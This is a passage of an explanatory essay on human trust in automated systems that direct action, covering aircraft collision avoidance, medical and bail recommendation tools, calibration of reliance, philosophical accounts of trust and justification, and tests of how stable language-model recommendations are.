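# Human trust in automated systems that direct action

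## What it means for a system to direct action

Many automated systems tell people what to do. A navigation app directs a driver to turn left, hospital software proposes a drug and dose, a risk-assessment tool recommends that a judge release or detain a defendant, and an airliner's warning system orders the pilots to climb. Other systems only give information, such as a thermometer that shows the temperature or a forecasting model that gives the chance of rain. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades what leads people to trust either kind, and whether that trust helps them follow good output and reject bad output. The problem changes somewhat when the output names an action, because a person can then act without forming any view of the situation.

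### One system at four stages

For example, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on most airliners gives pilots both information and instructions within about a minute. It works independently of air traffic control. About once a second, it sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply. TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, gets its altitude from the reply itself, and uses a directional antenna to find its rough bearing. A cockpit display shows each aircraft as a symbol, with a number for how far above or below it is flying, which gives the pilots information but not yet instructions.

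TCAS also divides the distance between the two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate how long they have before they are closest. At 6 nautical miles and a closing speed of 800 knots, that is 27 seconds. It projects both altitudes forward, and when the time falls below a threshold (roughly 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude) and the vertical gap looks too small, the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic". This warning, called a traffic advisory, identifies a threat without specifying a manoeuvre. Pilots still know from their training that they should look for the other aircraft and get ready.

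If the aircraft keep converging, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before their closest point. This is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The software estimates how much vertical separation a climb and a descent would each give. It generally chooses the direction that gives more, with a preference for keeping the aircraft from crossing each other's altitude, and then looks for the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. For a climb, the pilots hear "Climb, climb", and their instruments mark the vertical speed to fly. In most aircraft a pilot flies the climb by hand, but on some newer airliners the autopilot flies it while the pilots watch.

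These steps match the four functions in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Later writers often call these functions stages. To help designers decide what to automate and how far, the paper gives each function its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so one machine can sit at a different point on each scale. Even in an older aircraft, TCAS is quite far along the scale for selecting an action because it offers only one manoeuvre, but the pilot alone flies that manoeuvre.

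### Reports and directives

A report is an output that states a measurement, an assessment or a prediction without naming an action, while a directive names an action for a person to take. The traffic display and the traffic advisory are reports, and the resolution advisory is a directive. When the autopilot flies the climb, the pilots have no instruction to carry out, and they can show trust only by leaving the controls alone.

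Sebok and Wickens (2017), in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, make the same main distinction, between help with working out the state of the world and help with deciding what to do about it. In medicine, this distinction separates a diagnostic aid from a treatment recommendation. In their statistics example, one software package gives an estimate with a confidence interval, while another recommends that the researcher accept or reject the hypothesis.

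To issue a directive, a system needs a rule for turning predictions into actions, which the predictions themselves don't contain. Suppose two aircraft will pass within 200 feet of each other in 27 seconds. That prediction is the same in both cockpits, but if both aircraft carry TCAS, one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend", because the two units exchange messages to select opposite directions.

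Often the rule has to put a price on outcomes. Take a program that estimates the probability *p* that a patient has a disease. Let *U* be the cost of treating a healthy patient and *M* the cost of leaving a sick one untreated, and assume for simplicity that treatment averts the whole of *M*. Treating is then the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *U*, which is the same as *p* > *U* / (*U* + *M*).

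If a missed case is nine times as bad as an unneeded treatment, the threshold for treatment is a 10% chance of disease. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. If two programs both estimate that a patient has a 20% chance of disease, the one with the 10% threshold recommends treatment and the one with the 25% threshold recommends waiting.

Sebok and Wickens see a problem for trust when a program recommends treatment rather than only a diagnosis. A diagnosis is eventually right or wrong, so anyone can score a diagnostic aid for accuracy. A treatment program has to weigh the downsides of each option, and there is no reason to assume it weighs them as the physician would, let alone the patient. A physician may therefore think a recommendation is wrong even when the diagnosis behind it was right, and will tend to see the program as less reliable than a purely diagnostic aid. This means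 someone who refuses a directive may still trust the prediction completely.

The distinction between reports and directives is less clean than the definitions suggest. Reports also involve judgments about which errors are worse, since whoever set the threshold for a traffic advisory had to trade needless warnings against late ones. A report can also work as a directive when everyone knows what must follow it, as with a fire alarm in an office. And a directive need not rest on the system's own prediction. Sebok and Wickens mention a physician who enters her own diagnosis and asks the program only for a treatment. The distinction is still useful because a person who receives only a report has to supply the rule for choosing an action, while one who receives only a directive may never learn what rule was used.

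### Recommendations and commands

A directive can be a recommendation, which the person may decline, or a command, which the person is expected or obliged to carry out. Both can be phrased as imperatives, so grammar does not reliably distinguish them. When a navigation app says "Turn left", the driver can go straight on and the app will just plot a new route. When a cockpit alert says "Climb, climb", airline crews are expected under their procedures to respond within seconds unless they judge that doing so would be unsafe, though flight records show that they do not always comply.

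Whether a system is recommending or commanding depends on the rules around it, not its tone. Those rules determine who checks whether a person complied and what happens if they refused. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines, cites work in which dominant users liked software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users liked "Perhaps you should do this". Both phrases are recommendations, because neither user has to do what the software says. The difference between a recommendation and a command can be a matter of degree. If a hospital lets doctors overrule a program but requires a written justification every time, the program's recommendations become somewhat more like commands.

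What it means for a system to direct action also depends on its level of automation. At a low level of automation in action selection, a system suggests one or more options and waits for a person to decide. At a higher level, it announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone vetoes it. Doing nothing then counts as consent, so the record is the same whether the person trusted the system or wasn't paying attention.

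### Trust, reliance and compliance

Lee and See found that researchers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions and, in a few cases, as the behaviour itself. They defined it instead as a person's attitude that a system, or someone else, will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the reason. Compliance is the form of reliance in which a person follows a system's directive.

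To connect the attitude to the behaviour, Lee and See borrow a chain from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For a pilot, the belief might be that TCAS has rarely given a bad instruction. The attitude is trust in it, the intention is to climb if it says to climb, and the behaviour is the climb. (What a pilot must assume about the altitude data and the software for that trust to make sense is a further question.)

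People can trust a system without acting on that trust. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. A pilot who is certain that he has the other aircraft in sight might stay level despite a TCAS instruction to climb, even though he trusts the system.

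Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they think little of. This is quite common when a system gives commands. One pilot climbs because she trusts TCAS, another doubts it but climbs because the airline's procedures say so, and a third had already seen the other aircraft and was about to climb anyway. The flight recorder shows the same climb for all three. Lee and See make the related point that trust tends to matter less in stable, hierarchical workplaces that run on procedures, because the procedures remove much of the uncertainty. A cockpit is a fairly good example.

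Behaviour is a standard measure of trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists compliance, rates of agreement, decision time and delegation among the usual measures, on the principle that people who trust a system are more inclined to follow it. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the link between how operators rate a system and how they use it varies widely in strength. Inferring trust from behaviour seems reasonable when people can decline without consequence. The inference is weak when the system issues commands, because the command alone could explain why people comply.

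Even when people are free to reject a system's advice, their agreement with it can be a coincidence, because they may have reached the same answer alone. One way to address this is a sequential experiment, in which people typically answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design.

### Calibrated trust

More trust is better only if the system deserves it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust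 is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

Appropriate trust requires more than the right average level. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates a more capable system from a less capable one, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to the right component at the right moment. TCAS shows why specificity matters. Its altitude data are much more accurate than its bearing data, so a pilot has good reason to follow an instruction to climb and little reason to turn left based on the traffic display. Below about 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS issues no resolution advisories, so the absence of one is weaker evidence of safety there than at cruising altitude.

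### Counting the errors

Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Both can be expressed as error rates, most naturally as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts and the share of correct outputs that the person rejects.

In a hypothetical example, a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ann accepts all 100 answers, so her over-reliance (the share of wrong answers she accepts) is 20/20, or 100%, and her under-reliance (the share of right answers she rejects) is 0/80, or 0%. Ben accepts 72 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, so his over-reliance is 4/20, or 20%, and his under-reliance is 8/80, or 10%. Cal also accepts 76 answers but picks them at random, so on average he accepts about 61 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

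| User | Answers accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Ben | 76 | 20% | 10% | 88 |
| Cal | 76 | 76% | 24% | about 66 |

The last column follows because rejecting one answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the other. Ben ends up with the 72 right answers he accepted plus the 16 errors he caught.

An experimenter who recorded only how often people accepted the output would see no difference between Ben and Cal. But Ben accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, a gap of 70 percentage points, while the gap is zero for both Cal and Ann. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and act on the difference. On their account, Ann lacks it even though she does well, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is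 merely complying.

That judgement may be a little unfair to Ann. The two rates measure her behaviour, not what she thought of the system. She might have expected it to be right about 80 times in 100, in which case her trust matched its overall accuracy. If she would have got only 65 answers right alone and could not spot the system's mistakes, accepting all its answers was the best she could do. Her 100% over-reliance counts against her only if she had information that could have exposed some of the 20 errors. Otherwise, it has more to do with what the system's designers let her see.

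Calculating the rates also requires deciding which outputs were right, which is harder for directives than for reports. In the earlier example of the patient with a 20% chance of disease, the program recommends treatment, the doctor agrees, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The directive was wrong if judged by the outcome, but it was right under the program's own rule, under which a missed case is nine times as bad as an unneeded treatment, and refusing it would have been an error. An experimenter has to choose a standard before counting, and the same doctor can appear over-reliant under one standard and well calibrated under the other.

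## What trust assumes about inputs and processes

A pilot who follows a TCAS instruction to climb relies on several assumptions. The other aircraft's transponder must be sending its true altitude, and the software must be projecting both flight paths correctly. There must be nothing above her that would make climbing dangerous, and she must have enough time to climb. The designers must also have struck a tolerable balance between the risk of needless manoeuvres and the risk of collisions. She probably doesn't think about any of this in the seconds she has, but her trust makes sense only if all of it is true or nearly true.

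The same assumptions apply to any system that directs action:

1. Inputs: the data measure what they should, and they are current and uncorrupted.
2. Inference: the conclusion that the system draws from the data is sound in this case.
3. Context: the system has taken in whatever else bears on the action.
4. Costs: the system's rule for choosing an action weighs the possible harms as the person would.
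5. Execution: the person can carry out the action in time, and someone will notice if it fails.

Following a directive without further thought requires all five assumptions. Believing a report requires only those about inputs and inference, because a report leaves the choice of action to the person.

### How each assumption fails

Inputs can go wrong even when every measurement is correct. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a diagnostic program that reads patients' electronic records. If the hospital replaces its record-keeping software, new entries may have a different format from those the program was trained on. The program can then misread them, although the facts about the patient haven't changed, and the doctor sees only the resulting diagnosis. Faulty sensors are a more familiar cause of bad inputs and have contributed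 to accidents.

Inference can fail even when every input is accurate. In another of Hatherley's examples, a celebrity announces that she has a rare disease, and many more people ask their doctors about it. The program's diagnoses may then get worse because it learned from a different mix of patients.

How often an alarm is right depends on how common the condition is among the people it checks. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90% of people who have a condition and 5% of people who don't, and 1% of people have the condition. Among 10,000 people, 100 have it, and the alarm goes off for 90 of them. It also goes off for 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, the same alarm would be right two times in three. Someone who hears "90% sensitive" and expects nine alarms in ten to be right will trust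 it far too much in the first setting and somewhat too much in the second. At 1% prevalence, though, only about one in 940 people for whom the alarm stays silent has the condition.

A risk score can be accurate for a group and still be a poor guide to one member of it, and there may be no single correct figure for that person. Suppose 10% of people of a patient's age have a disease, and 30% of people with her symptoms do. She belongs to both groups, and there may be too few people who share both features to give a third figure. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates it with an incident at the historian John Hope Franklin's club in Washington. A woman took him for an attendant because he was the same race as the club's attendants, when whether he wore a uniform or dinner dress would have been a better guide.

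Missing context is a particular problem for directives. A program might correctly diagnose an infection and recommend the standard antibiotic when the patient is allergic to it and the only record of the allergy is on paper at another clinic. The diagnosis would still be correct, but the recommendation could kill her. It is also hard for designers to guarantee that a system has all the relevant context, because the facts that might bear on an action are more open-ended than those needed to predict one outcome.

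A system may weigh outcomes wrongly because its designers and the person want different things. Juan Durán (2025) points out in *Beyond transparency* that once programmers have coded a concept such as health into a system, the system applies it to everyone. A program might define health by normal biological measurements, but a community that considers blood transfusions harmful will regard a member who has had one as unhealthy, whatever the measurements show. The program might recommend a transfusion to someone from that community even if all its medical predictions were correct.

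Even when people agree on what counts as harm, they can disagree about how much each harm matters. As with the treatment program earlier, acting is worthwhile once the risk exceeds *U* / (*U* + *M*), where *U* is how bad needless action is and *M* is how bad a miss is. If a miss is nine times as bad as needless action, the threshold is 10%, so a reported risk of 20% is enough to justify acting. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50% and the same risk is too low.

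Whether to act on the imaginary alarm depends on the same thresholds as well as on its accuracy. At 1% prevalence, an alarm means a 15% chance of the condition. A person should act on every alarm if a miss is nine times as bad for them as a false alarm, even though about 85% of the alarms are false. They should ignore every alarm if the two errors are equally bad.

This arithmetic assumes that the action works. If it prevents the harm only a fraction *s* of the time, perhaps because the person starts too late, the threshold rises to *U* / (*U* + *s* × *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless action, and the action works one time in three, the threshold is 25%, and a risk of 20% no longer justifies acting.

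Execution also includes noticing when things go wrong. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses. In Durán's account, its error messages were cryptic, its operators had too little training to interpret them, and it had no backup to stop a software fault from becoming a catastrophe. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane.

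### Does a report really need less?

Suppose, again as an illustration, that each assumption holds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The two assumptions behind a report would then both hold about 96% of the time (0.98²), and all five behind a directive would hold about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

Those figures are a little crude. They give the chance that every assumption holds, which differs slightly from the chance of a good outcome, since an instruction based on bad data can still be right by luck. The assumptions are also unlikely to be independent, because one broken record system could spoil both the inputs and the context. But however the failures overlap, the chance that all five assumptions hold must lie between 90% and 98%, so the figure that assumes independence is close to the worst case.

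A more serious reply is that a report leaves the last three assumptions to a person, who also errs. If she gets each of context, costs and execution right 98% of the time, the decision as a whole is sound 90% of the time, the same as with the directive. At 95% on each, the figure drops to 82%, and at 99% it rises to 93%. So the report leads to better decisions only if the person handles those three things better than the system does.

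Whether the system or the person has better information depends on the setting. Two crews on converging courses have no time to work out which way the other will go, but their TCAS units have already coordinated opposite directions. A pilot with only the traffic display would probably do worse. A patient choosing between a harsh treatment and a mild one, however, has much better information than any program about how she weighs an extra year of life against months of nausea.

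A person who relies on a report has to take only two assumptions about the system on faith, but it doesn't follow that people decide better with reports. A report does make the remaining work visible. A doctor who reads "bacterial infection" knows that she still has to choose a drug, and may ask about allergies as she does so. If she reads the name of a drug instead, she can still ask about allergies, but nothing prompts her to. Experiments are needed to show how often people keep checking, and the authority of an instruction or fear of blame for ignoring it may affect how often they do.

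The boundary can also shift. A physician who enters her own diagnosis makes the inference herself, and a report that arrives too late to use has its own execution problem.

### Performance, process and purpose

Few people can check these assumptions one at a time. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people can base their trust. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use. A pilot might trust TCAS because it has worked before, because she understands how it estimates when two aircraft will be closest, or because she knows its designers built it to prevent mid-air collisions.

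Each basis supports some of the five assumptions better than others:

| Assumption | Useful information | Basis of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Where the data come from and how often they are wrong | Process, performance |
| Inference | The record in similar cases, and whether the method suits this one | Performance, process |
| Context | Which facts the system takes in, and which situations it was built for | Process, purpose |
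| Costs | Whose harms the designers set out to prevent, and at what price | Purpose, process |
| Execution | How often people complete the action in time, and how failures come to light | Performance |

Performance is usually the easiest to observe, but it doesn't show how a system weighs the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of missed treatment. A program whose diagnoses are right 99% of the time could have any threshold for recommending treatment. A directive's record is also harder to judge than a report's, because following the directive changes what happens next. Anyone can check a forecast that gives a 90% chance of rain on each of 100 days by counting the wet days. But when a crew follows a TCAS instruction to climb and passes 700 feet above another aircraft, someone has to reconstruct from the flight data how close the two would have come had the crew stayed level.

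According to Li and colleagues, early models of trust in automation focused on performance, and later ones added the system's inferred intentions and the ethics of its actions. The broader list suits directives because they depend on whose interests the cost rule serves. But attributing intentions to a machine is awkward. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) note in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that theories of trust between people rest on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability applies fairly well to software, as functionality and reliability, but benevolence and integrity fit poorly because software isn't an agent.

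### Trust and mere reliance

Some philosophers would conclude that nobody can trust a machine. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that to trust a person is to rely on her good will. People can also rely on someone's habits, or on her fear of punishment, without trusting her. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, trusting someone means accepting that she could harm you while not expecting her to.

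On this account, a pilot can only rely on TCAS, as one might rely on Kant's daily routine, because it has no will, good or bad. When she says she trusts it, she might mean that she relies on it confidently, or that she trusts the people who designed, certified and maintain it. If the manufacturer had hidden a known fault, she could reasonably feel betrayed by the manufacturer, but hardly by TCAS itself. Lee and See's definition doesn't require good will, so it covers both her confidence in TCAS and her trust in its makers.

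For inputs and inference, it makes little difference which definition of trust is right, because a sensor is accurate or inaccurate regardless of what anyone intended. Baier's question about good will is much more important for costs, as long as one asks it about the people behind the system. For example, a navigation app could have perfect traffic data and an owner who takes money to route drivers past certain shops. Its predicted arrival times could be right every time, and a driver who judged it by that record would never notice the paid routing.

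A well-known objection to Baier's account is that relying on someone's good will isn't enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. This objection adds a condition to trust between people, but it doesn't make a machine any more capable of good will.

Baier also observes that trust has a scope. A trusts B with some particular thing C, and usually gives B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple may mean well, but he has taken on more than the parents gave him. Someone who tells a friend her troubles trusts the friend to know about her affairs, not to manage them. Likewise, a patient can trust a program to read her scan without wanting it to choose her treatment. In another of Baier's examples, we trust strangers in a foreign city to direct us honestly or to admit that they don't know the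 way. A system that always gives a route doesn't indicate when that route may be wrong, unless its designers have built in a way to do so.

### Believing a system without understanding it

Most users of TCAS or a diagnostic program could not explain how it reached a particular output, and with some systems nobody could. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask whether anyone can be justified in believing such an output. They write about computer simulations but think much of their argument extends to other uses of computers.

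A process is epistemically opaque to a person if she cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. Opacity therefore depends on the person. Someone who knows a processor's circuits, for example, can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". Most scientific simulations are *essentially* opaque, because human limits of time and memory make it impossible to check every step. If justification required such checking, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of most of their simulations.

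To avoid that result, Durán and Formanek adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup makes the next one more likely to be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it came from an unreliable one by luck. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, whether or not she understands how the simulation works.

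Evidence of reliability must then come from outside the process. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with the world.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. One group compared two epidemic simulations for Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented populations linked by travel.
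- A history of which methods have worked and which have failed.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) discusses an influential 2019 article by London, who proposed treating opaque AI as medicine treats drugs. Doctors prescribe drugs without being sure how they work, because medicine has methods for establishing that they work.

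One objection is that the evidence of reliability could itself be unreliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated needs a random starting arrangement, and if its random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results. Goldman's theory does not require anyone to justify the process. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect a researcher who calls a checking method reliable to give reasons. This creates a chain in which researchers justify each method by appealing to another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where it ends. The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because ordinary instruments such as thermometers have the same problem, and people still use them sensibly.

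Durán argues that technical performance alone doesn't justify believing a system's output. He wants two other kinds of evidence: a basis in established scientific knowledge, and acceptance by the relevant communities after testing and debate. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals. Roughly 730 of the photos showed people whom police wanted or courts had convicted. The network had a 0.954 probability of ranking a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that this still doesn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on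 laws and social conditions, and the network wasn't based on any knowledge of those.

The example also shows how a high score can hide failures of inputs and inference. The labels recorded who was wanted or convicted, not who had committed a crime. About 40% of the photos came from the criminal group. In an ordinary crowd, where that share would be much lower, the network would be wrong about many more of the people it classified as criminals, for the same reason that most alarms were false at 1% prevalence.

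Durán concedes that his account doesn't yet specify which indicators matter for a given system, or how to weigh them when they conflict. He also accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, while noting reports that IBM's claims were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. A Korean doctor would therefore have had little reason to rely on its American record, although the mismatch doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

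Hatherley takes this point further. Suppose a specialist favours one treatment and an opaque program recommends another. Reliabilism seems to imply that she should defer to whichever is more reliable. But the answer can differ between the whole population, the local community, a protected group and patients with one disease. Say the program is right 90% of the time overall and the specialist 85%, but among patients over 80 the program is right 70% of the time and the specialist 80%. For a patient of 82, the narrower comparison looks like the better guide. Yet narrower groups contain fewer cases, and the patient belongs to many of them. This is the reference class problem again, applied to the system's reliability instead of the patient's risk.

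Track records also go out of date. After an update, a program may give a different diagnosis for a patient whose symptoms and history match an earlier patient's in every relevant way. Two hospitals that update their copies separately can get different answers on the same day. Hatherley warns that the newer version may not be more correct. He also cites research in which updates made people working with a system much less accurate until they relearned when to rely on it.

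*Data over dialogue* (2025), a thesis on AI in medicine, disputes that opaque systems are worth having for their accuracy, because their advantage over interpretable ones appears exaggerated. It adds that doctors who use opaque systems will often be unable to answer basic questions about the reasons for a diagnosis or treatment. A reliabilist could reply that the doctor's belief is still justified. That may be true, but a patient who can't learn the reasons for a treatment can't tell whether she would have weighed the harms differently.

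Directives also pose a problem for computational reliabilism, which justifies belief in propositions. Propositions are true or false, and a directive such as "climb" is neither. It can be turned into a proposition, such as "climbing is the best thing to do now", but then someone must say what counts as best. A program that reliably recommends whatever prolongs life is not necessarily reliable for a patient who would prefer fewer months at home. So a proven record can justify following a directive only if the record measures what the person cares about.

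### Recommendations with no right answer to check

Nobody can establish the right answer to many of the questions people now ask language models, so there is no record to consult. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose examining how widely a recommendation holds when the question changes, and they call this scope of support its epistemic warrant. One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The question can be narrowed to engineering students or changed to cover a related group, such as high-school students.

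Warrant can't be observed directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it with a series of tests in which a model must choose between two options. The first kind of change that reverses the model's answer determines the rating:

| Change to the question | Rating if the answer reverses |
|---|---|
| None: the model answers it ten more times | No warrant |
| Same decision in other words, or with the options swapped | No warrant |
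| Narrower cases | Conditional warrant |
| Broader or related cases | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that never reverses gets a rating of strong warrant.

The tests covered 100 everyday and professional questions and seven models. The number of answers rated as having no warrant ranged from 25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A model's stated confidence was only a partial guide. Asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue, two models reported 100% confidence but reversed their answers when asked the identical question again. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but never changed its answer.

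Vardi and Sedoc had no correct answers to compare the ratings against, so they checked them against agreement among people, using about 21 human judgments per question. Higher warrant ratings were associated with more agreement for all seven models, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.59, and the association was statistically significant for six. They also tested six models on 40 questions for which experts had set or reviewed the expected rating in advance. Average ratings never fell as the expected rating rose, but the models gave the exact expected rating only 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model.

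This is decent evidence that the tests pick up something beyond confidence, but weaker evidence that a highly rated recommendation is good. Language models learn from human writing, so their answers may be steadiest where opinion is settled, whether or not that opinion is right. The ratings also vary by model. GPT-5.4 mini's answer got strong warrant and GPT-5.6 Sol's got none on the question of whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more to a project's total cost. Vardi and Sedoc accept that a model that resists changing its answers could get strong warrant for everything, and that a limited set of tests can miss the case that would have reversed the answer.

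The tests on narrower cases are probably the most useful for someone deciding whether to follow a recommendation, because they address context. A manager who learns that the advice reverses for engineering students knows which fact to find out first. The tests help much less with the other assumptions. If the manager typed last year's prices into her question, the model could give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

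## Why an instruction may change behaviour more than a prediction

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may know that a program rates him as a moderate risk. If a new policy then recommends release for everyone at moderate risk, the judge learns nothing new about the defendant but may still become more likely to release him. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) reports such a shift among bail judges in Kentucky.

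A recommendation might change a judge's behaviour more than a prediction for at least four reasons. It might change what she believes about the risk, what consequences she would face for a mistake, how much work she does before deciding, or whether she thinks the decision is still hers. More than one of these can apply at once, and some have little to do with trust.

### Belief

A directive can carry information that gives its recipient good reason to take it into account. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is equally likely to belong to a group in which 10% of people reoffend or to one in which 40% do, so she puts his risk of reoffending at 25%. A program recommends release for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and detention for the rest. If it recommends release, there is an 80% chance that he belongs to the first group, and her estimate should fall to 16% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 ×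 40%). If it recommends detention, her estimate should rise to 34%.

The information in a recommendation explains why it has more effect than silence, but not why it would have more effect than a prediction. A recommendation usually contains less information than the prediction behind it. If a program recommends "release" for every risk below a threshold, someone who has already seen its estimate of 16% should learn nothing more about the risk from the recommendation.

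Albright tests the belief explanation, that recommendations work only by informing judges about risk. Officials in Kentucky could already tell judges each defendant's risk level before the state introduced its recommendations, so if this explanation were right, the recommendations should have changed nothing. But they raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

A weaker version of the belief explanation could still be true despite that result. Kentucky's program rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk, which ranks them without giving a probability. A judge who had assumed that "moderate" meant a 40% risk might lower her estimate on learning that legislators considered it safe enough for release. A doctor who knows that her patient has a 20% chance of infection might infer from an instruction to treat that the drug has few side effects. An experimenter would need people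 who already know both the probability and the consequences of each choice to rule this out.

If the belief explanation is right, people should also follow an accurate program more than an inaccurate one, and people with little information of their own should follow it most. The explanation would be hard to defend if people followed a program's recommendations just as often after learning that it chose them at random.

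### Blame

Albright's preferred explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. Her model assumes that judges care only about their reputations. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime or misses court, but nobody can find out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. Detaining people still has some downside for the judge.

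Let *r* be the risk that the defendant offends or misses court, *E* the cost to the judge of a visible error, and *D* the cost to her of detaining him. Releasing him is worthwhile for her as long as

*r* × *E* < *D*, which is the same as *r* < *D* / *E*.

If *E* is 4 and *D* is 1, she releases defendants whose risk is below 25%. If a policy recommends release and she can point to it when something goes wrong, *E* might fall to 3, which raises the threshold to 33%. Before the policy, she would have detained a defendant with a 30% risk, because 0.3 × 4 is more than 1. With the policy, she releases him even though her estimate of his risk is the same, because 0.3 × 3 is less than 1.

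This rule differs from the earlier one for treatment, *U* / (*U* + *M*), which counted the downside of treatment only when the patient was healthy. Here every detention has the same downside for the judge, since no one can tell which ones were needless. The example also assumes that the harsher decision always leads to detention. Kentucky judges often set money bail instead, and some defendants pay it and go free. If only half the defendants given the harsher decision stayed in jail, both thresholds would halve, to 12.5% and about 17%, but the recommendation would still raise the threshold by a third.

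Albright gives some anecdotal evidence that officials think this way. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later killed, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Albright also cites research in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. These cases suggest that fear of blame affects decisions, but they don't show how much of a recommendation's effect that fear explains.

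A recommendation can improve a judge's decisions by shielding her from blame. If a wrongful release does 3 units of harm to the public, but fear of headlines makes it feel like 4 to her, she will detain too many people without the recommendation and about the right number with it.

If people follow recommendations to avoid blame, recommendations should have the most effect when errors are public and traceable to one person. They should also change what people do without changing people's own estimates of the risk. An equally large effect in an experiment with anonymous decisions and no consequences would be evidence against this explanation.

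### A recommendation as a reference point

People might feel worse about a mistake if they made it by going against a recommendation, even if nobody else learns of it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss when she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. This loss can be imposed by others, as when a doctor who ignored an algorithm faces a malpractice suit. It can also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In this case, an outcome counts as a loss if it is worse than what would have happened had she followed the recommendation.

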